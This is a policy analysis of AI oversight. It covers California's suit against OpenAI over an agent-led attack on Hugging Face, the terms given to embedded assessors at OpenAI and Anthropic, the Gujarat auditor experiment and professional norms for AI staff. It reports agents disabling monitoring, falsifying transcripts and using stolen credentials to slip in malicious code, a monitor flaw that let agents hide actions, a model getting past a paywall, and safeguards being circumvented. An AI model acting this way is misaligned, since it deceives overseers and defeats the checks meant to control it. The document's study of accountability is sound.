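| Canadian minister's talks with OpenAI | ChatGPT, in public use | OpenAI has promised changes |

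### Is OpenAI paying for its honesty?

Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He listed what the company had done since the attack, including publishing a detailed technical report and independent reports. His argument is stronger if other developers have disclosed less, because suing the most open company may discourage its competitors from disclosing as much.

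This argument has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, but California has not sued either company over it. Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. The state's case cites the company's October report that its internal agents could disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. In September, OpenAI had adopted a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to a Reuters story relayed by Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The state's use of these disclosures may make the company's lawyers less willing to support that policy.

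California seems to be scrutinizing other developers too. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced the subpoena, described broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law.

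Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. It describes these as cases of AI acting without human control, which leaves open whether the models were being tested or were in use. The suit offers little guidance on improving monitoring, however, because the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI at all.

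It is also doubtful that OpenAI disclosed the most. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first announced the July breach. According to the state, OpenAI had published only about a third of the losses of control that it admitted to investigators. A long report about one attack doesn't show that a company has disclosed the rest. Nobody has published comparable figures for OpenAI's competitors, so a fair ranking isn't possible yet.

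Even if OpenAI were the most open company, that would not excuse deceptive statements or ignored warnings. The defence is more persuasive as an argument about sanctions. Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning suggests that a court should punish a failure much more heavily when the company hid it. California blurs the distinction between hidden and disclosed failures in its complaint by using OpenAI's own publications as evidence of wrongdoing while also accusing it of publishing too little. If the court can separate the two, it could encourage disclosure by penalising OpenAI heavily for withholding records, but a heavy penalty for the October report would have the opposite effect.

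### Slow cases and incomplete records

California sued 18 weeks after the attack ended, which is fast for a complicated case but slow compared with AI development. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. By the time a judge rules on how OpenAI tested its models in July, the company may have replaced both the models and the monitoring. An early court order could help, but the state would have to persuade a judge to issue one before hearing all the evidence.

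Investigators also depend on the company's own records. A subpoena can't produce logs that nobody kept. Even if OpenAI hands over everything, the records may be wrong, because its agents falsified parts of some transcripts. An agent that suppresses an alert may leave even less evidence.

State governments have few people who can understand AI developers' records. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a notice from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although the company was running its research model in a test. The wording may just be loose, but whether a model was released or being tested determines which safeguards should have been in place and which laws apply. States can hire outside experts, and a court can hear from experts on both sides, though OpenAI can probably afford more of them.

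Political will is less predictable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite these benefits to the state. Elsewhere, 42 states joined the June subpoena over ChatGPT, but only eight sued together in October, seven of them with Republican attorneys general. Some of the others may still be investigating or may have decided that the evidence was too weak.

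Many such cases end in a settlement, which can compensate victims and secure safety commitments years before a trial would. But a settlement also usually ends discovery, and the company may admit nothing while its documents stay unpublished in the state's files. California already has an agreement with OpenAI from the company's restructuring, so another negotiated agreement would not be surprising. A settlement could serve the public if it required OpenAI to publish a record of its losses of control and let outsiders check it. A large payment alone would raise the expected penalty for being caught but would not make later failures easier to detect.

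Lawsuits may achieve very little after the worst harms. The nonprofits quote a stock market filing from November in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the company responsible could not pay either, and neither a court ruling nor a settlement could fully compensate the victims.

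## Outside assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor can examine a developer's monitoring while it is running. A court usually sees the developer's records only after something has gone wrong, and a regulator mostly sees what the developer sends it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside researchers work in their offices, though on quite different terms.

### What an assessor can learn

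From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors agents used inside OpenAI. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

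A regulator who reads incident reports would probably never see that estimate, because a gap in coverage is not an incident. But the estimate matters a lot for judging the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 90% of the bad actions it examines. If it examines 75% of the traffic, it catches about 68% of all bad actions (0.75 × 0.9). At 94% coverage, it catches about 85%. The true share could be lower if agents misbehave more often in traffic the monitor doesn't examine.

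An assessor can also check whether a good test result is evidence of safety. A developer might train a model on exercises much like an outside tester's, so that the model passes without being any safer. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, gave the example of tests for whether a model resists being shut down. He said only someone with access to the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on those tests, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

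Outside testing used to come late in a model's development. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that, starting with GPT-4, the company gave outside groups early versions of its models to test before release. Pre-launch tests do little about a model that staff already use, or one still in training or testing, as the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was.

TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers think permanent outside observers could have prevented that attack. This seems possible but far from certain, since OpenAI's own staff saw agents passing messages on June 27 and let the test continue. An outsider with no stake in the results might have argued harder for ending the test, but would have had no power to stop it.

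Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't remove the examiner. An assessor invited by a developer can publish a critical report, or leave and say why.

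### Choosing the assessor and the questions

So far the developer chooses who assesses it. Anthropic has published four criteria for assessors: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

More than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a minimum standard for outside assessors in a public letter on September 18. It would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing the assessor or having other significant commercial business with it. The assessor could not accept payment that depends on its findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

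On the same day, Anthropic announced that its first embedded assessor would be Accenture, a large consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The two companies were already commercial partners, having set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, and they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. The choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with the researchers' standard, because a damning report from Faculty could hurt sales of a product that its parent company promotes.

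Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. It defended this as necessary because the work is urgent, but said that governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An investment of that size gives Accenture a strong interest in developers continuing to want its services.

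METR, an outside assessor, says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are probably common, because few people know enough to do this work and many of them have worked with a developer before. Excluding everyone with a personal connection might leave nobody competent, so the letter's focus on ownership, business and payment seems more practical.

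OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for the agreements it announced on November 16, the day California sued it. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their developers, and had already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in July, according to its *Scheming research*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works.

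Goodfire's role is the furthest from accountability because OpenAI doesn't have to answer to it, though its work may well make the models safer. Goodfire will publish some lessons, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use what it finds to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

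Once an assessor is chosen, it and the developer agree on what to examine. For the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had seven questions in scope, none about how OpenAI handled the incident. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report complained that the investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

Apollo's newer assignment has a more logical structure. It will examine four claims:

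- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they tried.

The fourth claim matters most for monitoring, because the third depends on it. A clean record in internal use proves very little if a model can plan sabotage without leaving signs a monitor would recognise.

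METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

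### Access to models, records and staff

METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how much an investigation can depend on access. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they could not run the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. So the investigators couldn't put the model in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it still attacked.

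The AI agents that helped the assessors read the transcripts ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless-sounding description. The model reading that transcript did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either model was lying, but it would be safer to use a model from a different developer. OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but a sufficiently capable open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could be a reasonable compromise.

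METR has much broader access at Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic sometimes shares architectural details after an internal review, but worries about leaks because the assessors may also work for other companies.

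Excluding customer data protects users' privacy but leaves a large part of monitoring unexamined. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models in training and internal use. Neither programme seems likely to let an outsider review a decision about public use, such as the one OpenAI's staff made about the first Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT account. An assessor could perhaps read a random sample of flagged conversations with names removed, although a long conversation can identify someone without a name.

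Staff can tell an assessor which records to ask for. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would discourage an engineer who thinks her manager ignored an alert from coming forward, and she is probably the person Apollo most needs to hear from.

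Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need a written statement from OpenAI or a gap in the logs to publish that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as fact, but much of what people know about a company never appears in its logs.

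### Company review, publication and follow-up

Developers have a fair reason to review an assessor's report before it is published, because it might describe an unfixed security flaw or reveal how a model was trained, both of which would interest a competitor. But the right to review also lets a company remove whatever embarrasses it, so the terms of the agreement matter a lot.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. It also suggested changes to the structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. It said they had not, except where the text noted otherwise. The published report was 91 pages long and still contained a good deal of evidence.

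The terms were more restrictive for the test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more openness in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a similar method with several developers. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report.

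Apollo's new terms with OpenAI are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI can't veto findings under these terms, but it could leave Apollo with so little published evidence for a conclusion that readers could easily dismiss it.

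Anthropic has given METR the strongest publication rights of any assessor in these programmes. Anthropic can't block findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what assessors could publish, but that Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations.

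A report has less effect if nobody checks whether the problems it found were fixed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around all the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, a model for public use, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explained. The repairs are what reduce the risk, and in both cases the public had to rely on the developer's word for them. A short return visit might have been enough to check them.

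### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Who pays | Other business ties | Days or months | Systems and records | Staff interviews | Redaction rights | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | No fee; OpenAI provided model use worth about $400,000 | METR also evaluates OpenAI's models | Six days on site | Transcripts of models under test, but no use of the main model | Staff answered questions | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | METR and Redwood |
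| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Earlier assessments and joint research | Four months | Selected models and records from training, tests and internal use | Staff whom OpenAI approves; others only with its involvement | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo, in two reports |
| METR at OpenAI, under the November agreement | METR's policy is to take no payment | METR also evaluates OpenAI's models | Unclear | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
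| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Alignment tests, approved models and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Unclear | The inner workings of models in training | Unclear | Unclear | Goodfire, though mainly for OpenAI's staff |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Helps bring Claude to corporate customers | Investment planned over five years | Access like an employee's is the aim; more limited at first | Direct conversations are the aim | Weaker publication rights than METR's | Unclear |
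| METR at Anthropic | METR | Works with Anthropic on other projects | Began by October 2026 | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Reviewed part of an earlier risk report | Unclear | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication | SecureBio, with approval |

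SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Assessors at the middle level will get more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is at the top level. Graduated access makes sense for an assessor that has not yet shown it can keep secrets, but Anthropic decides who moves up, so an assessor that wants more access may hesitate to annoy the company.

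METR keeps its Anthropic team separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see the team's work. This helps prevent leaks but does less to address the possibility that METR as a whole values its relationship with the company.

### Pledges of employee-level access

In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside assessors in the company. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would do the same and promised the assessors "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's agreements gave its assessors much less access than that.

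Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. A message there could show that an engineer had worried about an alert long before anyone wrote an official account of it. Mother Jones added that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams, and objected to OpenAI giving each assessor different terms.

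OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that the field has no agreed standard, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But Altman did not need one to keep his promise, because he had already compared the access to an employee's. By November, OpenAI could also work from METR's October proposal that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic had already given six METR employees access close to what Altman described, so such access was evidently possible.

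There are good arguments for starting small. Not every employee of an AI developer can see everything, and OpenAI is working with four outside groups, some of which also work with its competitors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of credible assessors and said nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he insisted that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI was under more pressure than that suggests, since it said in its announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But no law obliged it to sign these particular agreements, so it can also change or end them.

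### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Companies in other industries have long chosen and paid their own inspectors. The best evidence on how this affects inspection results comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain plants with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, a plant hired a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire somebody else next time.

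The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the ordinary system and changed several things at the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not pick a lenient one.
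- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool instead of letting the plants pay.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the readings, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass.

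Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. How truthfully auditors reported seems to have depended heavily on who paid them and whether anyone might check their work.

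The plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions. This was a modest average change, but most of it came from the worst polluters. The regulator tended to punish extreme violations most severely, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Each plant in the reformed group got the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Central payment by itself might have done little if auditors could still invent readings without visiting the plants.

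### How AI assessments compare

AI developers choose their own assessors, which was also the central weakness of the ordinary Gujarat system. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on developers for access. LessWrong commenters on the Hugging Face report noted that OpenAI could decline to invite METR and Redwood next time. For a group whose reputation rests on studying unreleased models, losing access could be as damaging as losing a fee.

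Random assignment would reduce assessors' incentive to write lenient reports in order to be rehired. If a public body drew one of five qualified groups by lot for each assessment, each group would have a one in five chance of getting the next job, however harsh its last report had been. With so few groups, the one drawn may lack the skills for a particular question. Frequent changes of assessor would also be a drawback, because a group needs months to learn a developer's systems. Limiting the lottery to groups with the right expertise and appointing them for perhaps a year might solve both problems.

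Back-checks, in which a second group reruns part of an assessment on the same logs without knowing the first group's conclusions, would be easier to introduce. They would be especially useful where AI models do much of the reading, because they would show how far the conclusions depend on which model was used. METR and Redwood worked on their investigations together, so they did not check each other in this way.

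The Gujarat auditors had two advantages that are harder to copy. They compared instrument readings with a legal limit, whereas nobody has agreed what share of dangerous conversations or agent actions a monitor should catch. They also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. An embedded assessor's findings go to the developer and, in part, to the public. California's attorney general could use them in a lawsuit, but no authority has to respond to them. Honest reports probably reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants expected consequences. The same reports might have changed much less if they had gone only to plant managers.

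AI assessors have one advantage over an auditor who visits a plant a few times a year. A factory can run its filters on the day of a visit and switch them off afterwards. An assessor with full access to a developer's logs can examine any day, including those when nobody expected an inspection, provided the logs are complete and no agent has altered them.

### What Illinois and California could change

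State legislation could address some of these weaknesses. Illinois's SB 315 would require independent audits of the largest developers, so they could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite assessors. But compulsory audits are not necessarily honest. Gujarat's compulsory audits failed while plants could choose and pay their auditors. The benefit of a mandate like Illinois's therefore depends heavily on how strictly it defines independence and on whether a public authority checks the auditors' work.

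Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models and developers, and could revoke the licence of any body that did the job badly. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The scheme resembles Hadfield's idea of a market in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them.

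The risk of losing its licence would discourage a licensed body from being too lenient. But developers would still choose which body assessed them, and if several competed, the least demanding one might attract the most business. The legal protection could also reduce the pressure that lawsuits now put on developers. If a certifier missed a gap in a company's monitoring, victims might find it harder to win damages from that company.

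California's AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. It would also restrict auditors from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. This would address a temptation that a ban on fees does not, since AI developers pay very well and an assessor may hope to work for one. AB 1405 would not itself require audits, so it would matter mainly alongside a law that does.

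Neither California bill would assign assessors at random or pay them from a central fund. A state could do both fairly easily. It could charge developers a fee, as New York plans to do to fund its new AI office, and use the money to hire assessors itself. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward an assessor for a lenient report.

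## Professional norms and employees who speak out

A developer's own engineers and reviewers already see the alerts, the logs and the arguments over how to respond, while an outside assessor needs the developer's permission to get access. These employees can restrain the company by refusing to do careless work, as members of some professions do, or by telling someone else what they know.

### How a profession restrains an employer

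Suppose a construction company wants a structural engineer to approve a bridge with too little steel. In the United States, the plans for a public bridge generally need a licensed engineer's seal, and she can withhold hers. The company may dismiss her, but her replacement will be licensed under the same rules. If she gives in and the bridge fails, the state's licensing board can end her career, which no single employer can do.

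The arrangement combines controlled entry, a code of conduct, peers who can expel a member, and a protected right to refuse. Each of these is weak without the others. For example, a code that nobody enforces is only advice, and expulsion has little effect if the expelled member can do the same work without a licence.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that refusing would cost her $100,000 in lost pay while she looked for another job. If she approves the plans, there is a 5% chance that the board will take away a licence worth $3 million over the rest of her career, an expected loss of $150,000. The licence therefore makes refusing the better choice for her, even if she cares nothing about the people who will cross the bridge. If the work needed no licence, approving the plans might trouble her conscience but would cost her no money.

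The right to refuse is often the weakest element. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor refused to keep developing a liquid medicine high in saccharin and resigned after the company demoted her. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against her, partly because the company had not yet begun testing the medicine on people. An AI researcher who objects to an experiment before anyone gets hurt could have the same problem.

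In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that professional norms make up for patients' inability to judge the quality of medical care. A patient can't try out an operation before paying for it, and may not know afterwards whether the doctor helped, because many people recover anyway. The doctor also knows far more than the patient. Society therefore expects doctors to behave differently from other sellers. They should recommend the treatment a patient needs, even when another would pay better, and they should not compete openly on price. Licensing also gives patients some assurance before their first appointment.

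This argument applies well to monitoring, because no subscriber can judge its quality. But a patient is present for treatment and wants to get better, whereas monitoring mostly protects people other than the subscriber. A professional duty would therefore have to extend to those people, as a structural engineer's does.

### What AI staff have instead

Two groups do most of the monitoring at an AI developer. Safety researchers study how models misbehave and build tools to detect when they do. Trust-and-safety staff enforce the rules on misuse, partly by reviewing flagged conversations.

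| Element | Licensed structural engineer | Safety researcher | Trust-and-safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry | State licence, after exams and supervised work | None; the developer hires whom it likes | None; the developer hires whom it likes |
| Code | Binding, with public safety first | Voluntary codes and informal research norms | Company policies and voluntary guidance |
| Peers who can expel | A state board can revoke the licence | None, though a bad reputation can hurt a career | None |
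| Right to refuse | Can withhold a seal; protection from dismissal varies | No seal to withhold; some legal protection for reporting dangers | No seal to withhold; probably less legal protection |

Safety researchers share some norms. In 2025, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Their recommendation is probably the closest thing the field has to a professional standard for monitoring. People at competing companies endorse it, and it could cost their employers money, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning might perform better. But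 no professional body can discipline a researcher who builds such a model.

Reviewers at AI developers do not belong to a profession with a duty to warn. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI allegedly overruled two employees who wanted to report a ChatGPT user to the authorities. If reviewers had such a duty, a manager could not simply have cancelled it. But reviewers who feared losing their licences would probably report many harmless people to the police.

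### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, updated its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but people don't have to belong to the ACM to write software.

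In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would act in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. They explicitly told one group to consider the ACM code and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

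A null result from 168 people doesn't rule out a small effect. People may also answer a questionnaire differently from how they would answer a manager who is waiting to launch a product, and the participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer would achieve little by circulating a code to its staff. It is much weaker evidence about licensed professions, whose members spend years learning the rules and can lose their livelihood by breaking them.

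### Licences and malpractice for AI engineers

A stronger option is to give such a code legal force. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to complete standard training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical rules. An engineer whose work fell below a minimum standard of care would be committing malpractice and could lose their licence.

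Sharma gives the example of the AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose and predict COVID-19. Later studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools, some of which hospitals were already using on patients. She thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell the tools if doing so could have ended their careers.

Malpractice law could also apply to monitoring. Courts generally judge doctors by what competent doctors customarily do, and a jury might similarly compare an engineer's choices about monitoring with what competent engineers at other developers do. Sharma points out that an engineer who followed customary practice has a defence in court. Customary practice would also give an engineer a good answer to a manager who wanted to skimp on monitoring.

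But customary practice may be poor or may not exist. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has suggested treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers because their field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma answers that making AI engineering a profession would force the field to mature. That may be right in the long run, but until then a court that relied on custom could excuse whatever the largest developers did.

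Licensing can also protect incumbents. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that doctors used their control over entry to keep competitors out, and Arrow accepted that licensing restricts supply and raises costs. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers without a licence, though some of the gap may reflect skills that their survey missed. In AI, licensing could benefit large companies as well as engineers. Many of the people qualified to write the exams work for a few large developers. Those developers can also afford to train and license their staff, which a start-up or a volunteer project might be unable to do.

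A narrower rule would reduce this problem. A state could require a licensed engineer to approve the monitoring at the largest developers and leave everyone else free to build models. But the developer would still employ that engineer, and the aviation industry has already tried something similar.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. These authorised representatives had more formal power than anyone who monitors AI systems has today, because the company could not simply ignore them if they withheld approval. But Boeing paid them and managed their careers. The FAA had dealt with such engineers more directly under an older system.

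The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this system after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, during the plane's certification. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

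The survey measured perceptions, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But the committee also found a case where the engineers' formal duty to the FAA seems to have had no effect. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

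Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions before flying the MAX. An engineer who raised a problem with MCAS could therefore have put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk if the fix required more pilot training.

In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who becomes an authorised representative and let it penalise managers who interfere with these representatives. A licence for AI monitoring staff would probably need similar protection from the start. Staff would also need a regulator to take their concerns to, since a right to withhold approval is hard to use when all their superiors work for the same company.

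### Where an employee can take a concern

An employee with no professional body to support her can first raise a concern inside the company. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for this. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. The channel could help directors who otherwise hear only what managers choose to tell them. But if only a few people knew that someone had switched a monitor off, the company may soon work out which of them reported it.

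SB 53 also prohibits a developer from retaliating against employees who report a problem if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate the problem. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees.

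The burden of proof in these cases favours the employee. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

These terms would do little to protect a reviewer in a case like Tumbler Ridge. Reviewing ChatGPT accounts for violent threats may not count as managing critical safety incidents, and the shooting fell well short of a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The police in British Columbia are also not on the law's list of recipients for protected reports. California has a broader law for employees who report illegal conduct, but OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to warn anyone.

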